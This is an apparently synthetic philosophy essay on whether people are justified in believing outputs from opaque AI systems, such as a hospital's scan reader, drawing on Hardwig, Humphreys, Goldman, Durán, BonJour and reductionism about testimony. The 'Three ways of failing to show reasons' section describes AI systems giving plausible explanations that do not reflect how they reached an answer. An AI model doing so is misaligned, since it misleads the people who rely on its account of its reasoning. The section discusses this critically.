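# Trusting testimony from a source that cannot show its reasons

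## Testimony, dependence and sources that cannot give their reasons

Much of what people know comes from other people. Nearly everyone knows their own birthday, for example, but only because a parent told them or a clerk wrote it down. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony and ask when a person is entitled to believe something on another's word. Most of their answers assume a human speaker who had some grounds for the statement and whom a listener could question, or blame if it proved false. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give accurate answers but do not fit that description.

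Suppose a hospital program reads a scan of a patient's lung and returns one word, "malignant". On earlier scans that biopsies later checked, the program was right about as often as good radiologists are. It gives no reasons, and the engineers who built it could not supply them either. The patient has to decide whether to believe that she has cancer.

Whether the word on the screen is testimony depends on the definition. For most purposes, testimony can be loosely defined as a statement that a source offers to others as true and that they may believe on the source's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes several stricter definitions. C. A. J. Coady required that the statement be evidence for what it states, that the speaker have the competence or authority to make it, and that the audience need evidence on some open question. Jennifer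 Lackey gave separate definitions for speakers and hearers. A speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information, and a hearer receives testimony by reasonably taking an act of communication to convey it, whatever the speaker intended. The scan reader might meet Lackey's definition for hearers if showing a word on a screen counts as communication, but it does not meet her definition for speakers unless software can have intentions.

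Most accounts of testimony require an intention, as the Virginia Tech thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out, and on most accounts AI systems have no mental states. The thesis examines two ways around this: change the concept of testimony, or keep it and model AI systems as if they were testifiers. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) was stricter, calling AI output "fake testimony" because it mimics an intentional act of communication without being one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, inherit the traces of people's testimony without a speaker's standing or responsibility. Even if the patient refuses to call the result testimony, she still has to decide whether to believe it.

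She wants justification, which is whatever entitles a person to hold a belief, whether or not it turns out true. A patient whose doctor reports a clean biopsy is justified in believing it even if the laboratory swapped the samples. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief has external justification if the process behind it is likely enough to produce true beliefs, whether or not anyone knows this. It has internal justification if the believer can give reasons for thinking the process is that reliable. Our patient could easily have external justification without internal justification if the program is excellent but nobody has told her anything about it.

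A defeater is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have, even when the information is wrong. In an example from Lackey, an optometrist tells a woman named Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. The drops happen not to affect her. She walks out, sees a badger in the car park and believes it is there. Her belief is true but unjustified, because she ignored a warning she had good reason to accept. Similarly, if a technician mentioned that the hospital changed its scanner last week and that nobody has tested the program on the new images, this could undermine a patient's justification for believing a correct result.

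Relying on something means counting on it to work, while trusting, in the fuller sense, means counting on an agent who could betray us and whom we could hold responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits Annette Baier with distinguishing the two by how people react to failure. An alarm clock that doesn't ring is a disappointment, but a friend who promised to wake you and couldn't be bothered has let you down. Some theories ignore this difference and treat all trust as a judgement that the risk is low. On Baier's test, though, the patient can only rely on the program. She may well trust the hospital, and its managers would betray that trust if they knew of a fault and kept quiet.

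### Hardwig's expert and layperson

The patient would have been in the same position before computers, since she could not have checked a radiologist's reading either. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He used the term epistemic dependence for relying on someone else for a belief when one does not have the reasons that support it.

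Hardwig considers an expert A, a layperson B and a proposition p. A has carried out the inquiry and has evidence for p. B has not carried out the inquiry but has good reasons to believe that A has, and therefore good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that this gives B a good reason to believe p.

Hardwig argued that B can rationally believe something on the word of an expert, A, even if B has not done the inquiry, may never be able to, and cannot assess or perhaps even understand A's evidence. He put himself in B's position on relativity. He had struggled desperately with first-year calculus and suspected that he could never reach the evidence, however hard he tried. He argued that in a complex culture, far more bears on most beliefs than any one person could learn. If people had to hold the evidence themselves, a very large share of their beliefs would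 be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, which he considered absurd. Someone who tried to think for themselves about everything would end up with crude and untested opinions. B can ask another expert, C, whether A is any good, but B then depends on C as well as A.

Later philosophers have disputed Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p. He argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it, and that if another expert has evidence against p, only A's findings weigh on the other side. His critics answer that a reliable expert's word is evidence in the sense that it ought to make B more confident of p. They seem to be right, but most of Hardwig's argument survives because, as he noted himself, it requires only that B's reasons depend on A's.

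The scan reader poses a problem for this kind of dependence because, on Hardwig's account, a sound chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who possesses the evidence. When the patient believes a radiologist, the chain ends with a person who looked at the image and saw, for example, a ragged edge on the nodule. When she believes the program, the chain runs from her doctor to the hospital to the engineers, who have a set of test results. Those results are reasons to think the program reliable, but they bear on this particular lung only through the program's general record. Nobody in the chain has the sort of reason that the radiologist had, so either the program itself counts as possessing the evidence or the chain ends without anyone who does. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardwig's picture of dependence to AI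 and acknowledges a dispute over whether such systems have justified beliefs. It sets the dispute aside on the ground that the systems' effects on people matter either way, which is reasonable for its purposes but leaves open whether the program can be the end of the chain.

Hardwig considered knowledge that no single person could have produced. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors that measured 47 "charm" events, which are traces of a short-lived kind of particle. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig argued that either an individual can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows it. Both options still assume that the evidence is spread among people.

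He also allowed that a layperson may sometimes refuse to defer, because the expert might have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions count for more from a layperson than from a fellow expert, who can test the argument without worrying about the character of the person making it. They apply poorly to a program that reads scans, since it has no career to protect, but fairly well to the company that sells it.

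### Opacity

In the physics collaboration, someone understood each part of the work even if nobody understood all of it. Paul Humphreys (2009) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computing removes even this partial understanding, because the calculations in most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. His definition of epistemic opacity is now the standard starting point. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the ...". It is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

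Which elements of a process are relevant depends on the process and the person. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step to be convinced and another finds it too trivial to mention. Opacity is therefore relative, and the scan reader may be more opaque to the patient than to its engineers, and less opaque next year than now. Opacity is also very common, because being unaware of one relevant element is enough. Most people's own eyesight is opaque to them, and they are generally right to believe their eyes, so calling a system opaque does not yet show that anyone is wrong to believe its results. Humphreys noted a long-standing question about whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) raises a different objection, that Humphreys's definition is too narrow.

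Humphreys had earlier attributed the opacity of simulations to their speed. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes him as holding that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine every step. Slowing down the scan reader would help less, because a radiologist who followed every multiplication might still not know which feature of the shadow on the lung led to "malignant".

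### Three ways of failing to show reasons

A source can fail to show its reasons because it has no access to them. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" reliably in front of red things. Some process in the bird explains the squawk, but the bird cannot tell anyone how it knows. Brandom likens it to a measuring instrument. The hospital's program cannot give an account of its reasons either, so sending the patient to medical school would not help her understand them.

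In other cases, the reasons are available but the hearer cannot follow them. Hardwig had this trouble with relativity. Physicists have published their evidence, but the reader does not know enough mathematics to understand it. Teaching may solve this. If it doesn't, another physicist can check the work for the layperson, whereas nobody can do this for the parrot.

A source can also state reasons other than the ones that produced its answer, as people do when they rationalise. If the hospital bought an upgrade in which a language model adds a paragraph about the nodule's ragged edge, that paragraph might be good medicine and still have no connection with how the program reached "malignant". An explanation is faithful only if it reports what produced the answer. Durán recounts a well-known image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background.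 If the classifier had also produced a sentence about fur and the shape of the head, the reason would have looked sensible but misled readers about what they were relying on. This failure is the most dangerous for a listener because it is harder to notice than silence or incomprehension.

Something similar happens when language models write about themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of their usual denial that they are conscious. The denial was almost absent from the vast body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues developers used to train them afterwards. If those dialogues account for the denial, it is poor evidence for or against consciousness. Šekrst's subject is self-description, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether the same thing happens when a model explains a diagnosis.

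### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can now take a sharper form. Each of the following claims has something to recommend it.

- (a) People gain justified beliefs by taking some AI systems' word.
- (b) Taking a source's word is justified only if it can give its reasons or someone answers for what it says.
- (c) These systems cannot give their reasons.
- (d) Nobody answers for what they say.

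Claim (b) allows a source to qualify in two ways. Claim (c) rules out one and claim (d) rules out the other, so if all three are true, nobody gains a justified belief by taking these systems' word, and (a) is false. Any three of the claims are consistent, but the four together are not, so at least one is false.

Claim (a) is hard to give up because a doctor who disregarded a program with a better record than her own would need an excuse. Claim (b) describes ordinary practice, in which people ask "how do you know?" and hold liars and careless speakers to account. Claim (c) is clearly true of a program that reads scans without giving reasons. It seems odd when applied to a chatbot, which produces pages of reasons, and whether it holds there depends on whether those reasons are faithful to how the chatbot reached its answer.

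Sparrow and Flenady supply the argument behind (d). They argue that asserting something is an act that brings a duty to defend it, and that machines cannot assert or testify because they cannot be responsible for their acts. On their view, a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it by taking responsibility for its truth. A person who could vouch for the output may also have little ability to verify it. Yet Sparrow and Flenady accept Brandom's point that one can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. If so, the squawk has some value as evidence before anybody vouches for it, which gives a reason to doubt (b). They answer that whoever draws the inference takes on the responsibility. The four main views disagree, among other things, about whether this answer saves the requirement that a person vouch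 for the output or weakens it.

Process reliabilists, who think that reliability is enough, reject (b). On their view, if the scan reader is usually right, the patient's belief can be justified even if she has no reasons and no responsible person stands behind it. Reductionists about testimony also reject (b), but they require her to have evidence that the program is reliable. An excellent record doesn't help justify her belief if she has never heard of it. Defenders of the assurance view, who think that someone must answer for a statement, hold a stricter form of (b). They reject (d) wherever a doctor, hospital or manufacturer stands behind the result, and they have to give up (a) where nobody does. Those who demand an explanation also hold a stricter form of (b). They reject (c) for any system that can give its real reasons, and they give up (a) for the program that shows only one word.

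Choosing among these views depends on five questions, several of which researchers have begun to test. Does past accuracy support trusting the next answer, when the patient and perhaps the scanner are new? Did an AI system actually use the reasons it states? Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or do they make every answer more convincing? Can an independent check, such as a biopsy, take the place of reasons? And can people and institutions take responsibility for a machine when they cannot work out for themselves whether it is right?

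## The view that reliability is enough

Process reliabilists think that the patient doesn't need reasons as long as the process behind her belief usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the classic statement of this view in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He left open whether someone with a justified belief can say what justifies it, which philosophers had often assumed, and whether she even knows that it is justified.

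He argued that the cause of a belief matters. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Mathematical truths cannot be false, so Nelson could not have been wrong, but he is plainly not justified.

Eyesight, memory and sound reasoning seem to produce justified beliefs, while wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation seem to produce unjustified ones. Goldman then asked what the good causes have in common, and answered that they mostly produce true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives two of his principles. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as seeing, that does not draw on earlier beliefs. A belief inferred from other beliefs is justified if those beliefs were justified and the reasoning is of a kind that usually leads from true premises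 to true conclusions. Goldman's theory leaves the required success rate vague, but it must be well above half and need not be 100%.

### Being right without knowing how

The best-known example comes from hatcheries, which separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch. In the version philosophers tell, an experienced sorter can identify a chick's sex at a glance and is nearly always right, but cannot explain how. (Real sorters can usually say something about what they look for.) It seems unreasonable to deny that the sorter's beliefs are justified, since the hatchery's income depends on them and they keep proving correct once the birds are grown.

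In Richard Feldman's example, retold in an Ankara University course handout, an expert bird-watcher and an excited novice see a bird land on a branch, and both immediately believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right and neither has gone through an argument, but only the expert is justified. A reliabilist can explain this easily, because the expert's way of identifying birds usually works.

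Forgotten evidence is a problem for the view that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to the reasons for it. Suppose a man read in a good encyclopedia, decades ago, that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. He still believes it but has forgotten where he learned it. Much of what people know about geography and history is like this, and on that view they would lose their justification as they forgot their sources. Reliabilists avoid this result because they hold that justification depends on a belief's history, which forgetting does not change. An opponent can answer that the man still has a reason, since his memory for such things is usually good. He does have that reason, but it concerns the reliability of his memory rather than the Danube. The scan reader's test record gives its users the same kind of reason.

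Simple reliabilism has the awkward consequence that two patients can have the same evidence even though only one of them has a justified belief. Suppose two hospitals use the same program. It works well at one, but a bad update at the other has made it no better than chance, and nobody has noticed. A patient at each hospital reads "malignant" and believes it. On this view, only the first patient's belief is justified. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with a demon who gives people experiences just like ours, all of them false. Some reliabilists accept the result and call the unlucky believer blameless but unjustified. Others judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. On their view, the second patient's belief can be justified only if her hospital's program counts as a normal process in abnormal conditions rather than a broken one.

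Reliabilists also need to explain defeaters. When Persia ignored her optometrist's mistaken warning and believed that she saw a badger, her eyesight was as reliable as ever, yet her belief was unjustified. Goldman proposed that a belief loses its justification if the person has another reliable process available, such as believing an optometrist, that would have led her to give the belief up. Later philosophers found counterexamples, but the theory still needs some such condition. Without one, a patient who heard that nobody had tested the program on the new scanner could ignore the warning and remain justified.

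### Learning from words

Goldman's processes take place inside one person's head, but testimony also involves a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg therefore includes the speaker's part in the process. If the speaker's perception fell just short of justifying the belief, the hearer's belief is not fully justified either, however sensibly the hearer listened. For the patient, the relevant process would then include both the program's calculations and her own reading of the screen.

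In her book *Learning from Words*, Jennifer Lackey went further and argued that we learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe, so the reliability that matters is that of their statements. On the usual picture, a speaker has a belief and uses words to pass it on. In one of Lackey's cases, a woman named Bertha has brain damage that makes her consistently mistake one animal for another and consistently lie about what she saw. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but tells people it was a deer. Nearly everything she says about these animals is therefore true, even though her beliefs about them are nearly all false.

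Stella's case is less contrived. She is a creationist schoolteacher who teaches the theory of evolution accurately but does not believe it. Her pupils seem to learn that the theory is true, although Stella cannot know this herself because knowing something requires believing it.

If only the statements matter, a source with no beliefs seems to lack nothing important. The blogger rodney, in *sotto voce*, doubts that this extends to AI, because Lackey's speakers are people whom a hearer could question. For a reliabilist, however, the chance to question a speaker is valuable only if it makes the hearer's beliefs more accurate. Questioning Bertha would not help, because she has no good reasons to give.

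### Durán's computational reliabilism

Juan Durán has adapted reliabilism to algorithms, beginning with computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) analysed Humphreys's opacity as a failure to reach and check every step of a justification. Someone who knows a computer's circuits can account for each step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do this for a large simulation. Mathematicians similarly cannot check a claim about all the natural numbers one number at a time, so they use methods such as induction. Durán and Formanek looked outside the computation for signs of reliability and settled on four: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is merely an artefact of the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

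Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this approach to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. According to the transparency definition, a person is justified just in case:

- (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output; and
- (b) the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.

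Durán defines a person as justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where by "true" he means adequate for the purpose at hand. To that end, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using various "reliability indicators".

One objection to the transparency definition is that a tool for looking inside an algorithm is usually another algorithm, as Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. Such a tool might produce a heat map of the parts of a mole that supposedly led to a diagnosis of melanoma, but a doctor who wonders whether the map is correct now has two opaque programs to worry about. This is a good objection to demanding complete transparency, but it does not show that a partial look inside is useless, and Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency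 as one more indicator of reliability. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, gives a simpler reason for not demanding complete transparency. Scientists who reason from observations always run some risk of error, even without a computer, so full transparency may be an unusually strict condition to impose on AI.

Durán prefers to think of reliability as a propensity to be right, not merely as a track record. He quotes William Alston's view that a reliable instrument would "usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". The difference matters because a good record can come from luck. If 1,024 programs guess at random whether each of ten nodules is malignant, then on average one of them will get all ten right, but it will still have only a 50% chance of being right about the next nodule. A well-made new thermometer already tends to be right, even though it has no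 record.

Durán and Formanek had put a similar idea in terms of probability, saying that the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. This is close to a truism, and a doctor can't use it to work out how likely the next result is to be right. No one can observe a propensity directly, so Durán needs indicators, which he sorts into three types.

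Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, along with how developers collected the data, chose the design and tested the system on unfamiliar cases. Durán's cautionary example is Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, the operators had not learned how to respond to them, and the machine had no backup for when the software failed.

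Durán uses "computer-based scientific practice" to mean how well an algorithm incorporates existing knowledge. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI to identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment. The system drew on a map of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which linked baricitinib to a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán imagines a twin system that suggests a drug from patterns in data alone. He argues that researchers should not simply accept the twin's suggestion, but could come to believe it after relating it to what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. The relevant knowledge also includes expert knowledge, which may vary from place to place. For example, only a fraction of the outputs of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer system, matched the judgement of doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

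The last type, the social construction of reliability, consists of debate, replication and the other ways communities accept or reject results. After the baricitinib proposal, other scientists warned that the drug could leave some patients vulnerable to further viruses, and the original team accepted limits on when to believe the system. Durán also discusses a program that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors assume that such a score compares patients who get the same care, and the asthmatic patients had received different care. A doctor who sent them home because of the score could have harmed them.

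Durán thinks good technical performance and sound science are not enough to make an algorithm reliable, even together. He also admits he has no general way to weigh the indicators of reliability or to settle conflicts between them.

### The face classifier

In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network used features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and it scored 0.9540.

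Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a fluke. They retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it could not find a pattern where none existed. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". In a later reply to critics, they reported that they had changed the network's design and retrained it without losing accuracy.

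Durán mistakenly takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. The score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the network rates a random photograph from the "criminal" group as more criminal than a random one from the other group. A network can rank faces well and still misclassify many of them if its makers choose a poor cut-off.

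Durán argues that even if the network had been 95% accurate, it would not have justified anyone in believing that a person was a criminal. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the movements of the planets well, although its account of them was fundamentally wrong. Researchers can also manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings. Durán's main objection is that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with anything that scholars know about these.

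He also argues that transparency would not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. This seems hasty, since an inspection showing that the network was responding to smiles would have given people an excellent reason not to believe the results. Durán mentions a similar reply in a footnote.

A plain reliabilist can reject the classifier without a theory of crime. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have convictions, a network that was right about 95% of each group would label 95 of the convicted people "criminal", but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six of the people with that label would have a conviction, so most beliefs of the form "this person is a criminal" would be false, even though 95% of the network's outputs were true. (Reliabilists notoriously struggle to say which of these figures measures the reliability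 of the process.) This difficulty did not show up in Wu and Zhang's own collection because roughly two-fifths of the photographs showed wanted or convicted people. Some people also commit crimes without being caught, and some people with convictions are innocent.

The harder case is a classifier that keeps being right, in every town and under every police force, although nobody can explain why. By Durán's definition, people would seem to be justified in believing it, since most of its outputs are true. But his complaints about mere data analysis suggest that they would not be, at least until the relevant scientists had assessed the results. If the definition is right, the classifier's lack of connection to criminology matters only as a reason to expect it to fail on new faces. This seems the better reading, since nobody faults the chick sorter for having no theory of chicks.

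### Whose reasons the indicators are

Durán's indicators look a lot like the reasons that reliabilism was supposed to free believers from having to give. Durán and Jongsma write that the reliability of algorithms "provides reasons for trusting" their results. If the patient has to know that developers tested the program and that radiologists debated its results, she needs reasons. Otherwise, it is unclear what the indicators add to the fact that the program is reliable.

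Part of the answer is that the indicators both make a program more reliable and give people evidence that it is reliable. Careful testing, for example, improves reliability because developers fix the faults they find. Durán compares the indicators to what makes a microscope trustworthy, such as the laws of optics, trained observers and a scientific community that can reject a bad observation. A student who looks through the microscope benefits from all of this and, on Durán's definition, is justified even if she knows almost none of it.

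A hospital choosing a program cannot merely hope that it is reliable, so its staff need to know about the indicators of reliability even if the patient does not. Reasons are therefore still needed, but they concern the program rather than the patient's lung, and the people who have them are mostly those who build, test and approve it. Computational reliabilism is more convincing as an account of how those people should judge a program than as an account of what the patient needs. Critics of reliabilism will say that the patient also needs some reason to trust the program, and will compare her to a clairvoyant who is reliable but has no evidence of it.

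Durán and Jongsma think that a justified belief does not settle what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects an increased risk that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may believe the algorithm and be putting safety first.

### Sources that do not know

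Many philosophers accept that nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Matteo Baggio (2025), in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, examines a precise version of this principle, on which a hearer who believes something solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony knows it only if the speaker does. On this view, testimony is like passing buckets of water down a line, where someone with an empty bucket has nothing to give. If programs know nothing, then the patient cannot learn from the program's word alone that she has cancer. A reliabilist might reply that she can still have a justified belief, but Baggio notes that similar principles apply to justification and to understanding.

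He argues that the principle is false, and begins with a similar one about inference. In an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a man looks at his watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58 p.m. and infers that he is not late for a 7 p.m. meeting. It is 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he is not late. Baggio thinks the man knows this because he could have reached the same conclusion from the less precise belief that it was about 2:58.

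Baggio's examples of testimony are Stella and an imaginary medical program, HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, which no expert has been able to explain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the program, which suggests a rare disorder called stiff-person syndrome and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors come to believe the diagnosis, confirm it and treat him. Baggio argues that the program is in the same position as Stella, because it handles good material competently and people learn something from it that it does not believe.

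The medical case is less convincing than Stella's. The program suggested only that Tom *might* have the disorder. His doctors therefore had only a promising hypothesis before the test, and afterwards they were no longer relying solely on the program. Baggio replies that they would probably not have thought of the test without the program, and that it had already given them a basic understanding of Tom's condition. His reply shows that the program helped them a great deal, but not that its output alone gave them knowledge.

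Stella's case does not refute a weaker principle, that only the first person in a chain of testimony has to know. The biologists who worked out the theory of evolution knew it was true, and Stella passes on what they found. Baggio mentions this principle but argues against the stronger one. His best example against the weaker one is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists knew the relevant physics but in practice could not work out many of the shapes, so AlphaFold's predictions did not come from anyone who already knew the answers. Likewise, nobody knew about the patient's tumour before the scan-reading program reported it.

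A defender of the weaker principle could say that biologists treat AlphaFold as an instrument. On this account, they infer a protein's shape from the system's accuracy, as people learn the temperature from a thermometer, so a principle about testimony does not apply. Reliabilists can agree, because the biologists still know the shape.

Baggio would rather call a program's output testimony. Some philosophers object that a testifier has to be subject to norms. He answers that we can judge a heart by how reliably it pumps blood without holding it responsible, and can likewise judge a program by how accurate and consistent its outputs are. This is a sensible standard for programs, but it will not satisfy philosophers who want norms so that someone is responsible for a false statement.

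### Reliable belief and reflective knowledge

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, agrees that reliability is necessary but not that it is enough. Someone who accepts a theorem because mathematicians do has a reliably formed belief, but someone who follows the proof has what Hila calls reflective knowledge, which involves access to the grounds of a belief and an awareness that one's way of forming it is reliable. No one can have reflective knowledge of everything. Commuters who cross a bridge depend on engineers, who depend on equations they may never have derived. Hila thinks this arrangement works because somebody has examined the reasons for each part of it. On this account, language models can give people beliefs with reliabilist justification, but they only transmit what people have already reasoned out and cannot produce reflective knowledge.

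The reliabilist half of this claim is too broad. Hila acknowledges that language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. If a model is usually right about chemistry but usually wrong about local bus times, a reliabilist should say that it can justify beliefs about chemistry but not about bus times.

Hila is also wrong that such systems only transmit what people have already worked out, at least if the claim is about neural networks in general, as much of the argument is. AlphaFold is a clear counterexample. Hila allows that networks can find new patterns, but holds that a pattern counts as knowledge only if people can explain it. The hatchery shows why this is too strict. Its owner can wait for the chicks to grow up, count the hens, and know that the sorter is reliable without any explanation of how she does it.

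A model can give a person reflective knowledge even if it has none itself. When a language model writes a new proof, a mathematician who checks each line has the reasons for the theorem, even if the model has no access to its own reasons. Hila's claim fits the scan-reading model much better, because that model returns one word and gives a radiologist no reasoning to follow.

Hila's practical worry still stands despite these objections. If reliable answers are easy to get, people may stop trying to understand things for themselves, and then a profession could lose the ability to set and revise its own standards. Reliabilism offers no protection against this, because a generation of radiologists could stop learning to read scans and every belief they took from a good program would still be justified. But they would be much less likely to notice when an update broke the program.

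## The view that the hearer needs evidence of reliability

In 1980, a year after Goldman published *What Is Justified Belief?*, Laurence BonJour described a man named Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no other information about where the President is.

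BonJour argued that Norman is not justified, because from his own point of view it would be an accident if the belief were true. Either Norman thinks he is clairvoyant without any reason to think so, or he doesn't think so and has no reason to keep a belief that popped into his head. *Spectrum Epistemology*, a University of Waterloo thesis on the debate between BonJour and Goldman, concludes from this that objective reliability cannot make up for subjective irrationality. A patient who believed the scan-reading program while knowing nothing about it would be in much the same position as Norman.

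Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman argued that Norman has a defeater. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed strange beliefs coming to him and later proving true, so the lack of such experiences is evidence that he isn't. This argument doesn't work if the President's trip is his first vision. It also applies poorly to the patient, who would not expect to have heard about the program's tests even if it had passed them all. Goldman later suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of good and bad processes, and that clairvoyance is on the bad list. That may explain why people refuse to call Norman justified, but it doesn't show that they are right.

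Others dispute the verdict. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what makes a believer responsible. The Waterloo thesis takes the middle position that Norman's belief is rational but not justified.

Other people could learn from Norman, whatever one says about Norman himself. If a newspaper editor recorded his beliefs about the President for a year and found them all correct, she would, like the hatchery's owner, have evidence that her source is reliable. Norman himself lacks that evidence. According to the view in this section, a hearer needs evidence of this kind.

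### Reductionism and its rival

This view is called reductionism about testimony and goes back at least to David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and no undefeated reason to doubt it. Her positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony themselves. Justification by testimony then reduces to justification by perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone said something, remembers how such statements have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true.

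Global reductionists think a hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect them. To check what Alice says, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill she may have to ask Carly, so she either ends up relying on Alice again or has to keep asking more people. No one has time to check a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology directly either. Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony is not a single kind of thing. For example, people are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics.

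Local reductionists require only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you have enough reason to believe him if you visited after his earlier announcements about pets and found they were true. Critics reply that three-year-olds would then learn nothing from their parents, since they have not lived long enough to check whether their parents are reliable. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger.

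Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested that children may have more evidence than this objection implies. Much of what a small child hears is about things she and the speaker can both see, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. She can tell where the speaker is looking, so she could learn early that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman did not insist on this. Fricker's solution was to require positive reasons of adults but not of young children.

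Non-reductionists think people have a right to believe what they are told, without positive reasons for trusting the speaker, unless they have reason to doubt it. Tyler Burge held that this right covers anything intelligible that someone presents as true, and does not depend on experience of how often speakers are right. Thomas Reid had argued in the eighteenth century that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other, and have some sense of when not to.

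In Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection, you are on your way home when you see some creatures from another planet drop a notebook. It seems to be in English, and you read in it that tigers have eaten some of the creatures' friends. You have no evidence that this is false, but you also have no idea whether these aliens are honest, whether they write fiction, or whether their words mean what ours do. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the notebook. If she is right, the absence of a defeater is not enough to justify believing testimony.

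### The default for a new AI system

The usual reasons for believing people by default don't apply well to AI. Reid relied on natural honesty, which software does not have, and on people's ability to sense who is untrustworthy, which may not work on software. Richard Foley held that people who trust themselves should also trust others, partly because others are similar to them. A chatbot's sentences are similar to a person's, but it produces them differently, so we can't assume a similar error rate. Burge's principle seems to cover the chatbot, since its answers are intelligible and look like statements of fact, but unfortunately it seems to cover the notebook too.

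The hearer should therefore treat a completely unknown system like the notebook and suspend belief until she has some evidence. But very few systems are completely unknown. The patient found the program in a hospital, and hospitals have strong reasons not to install something that guesses. Someone who opens a new version of a familiar chatbot knows how well the old one worked and who made it. Tim Kenyon defends local reductionism similarly, arguing that the traveller can use what she knows about the situation even if she knows nothing about the stranger.

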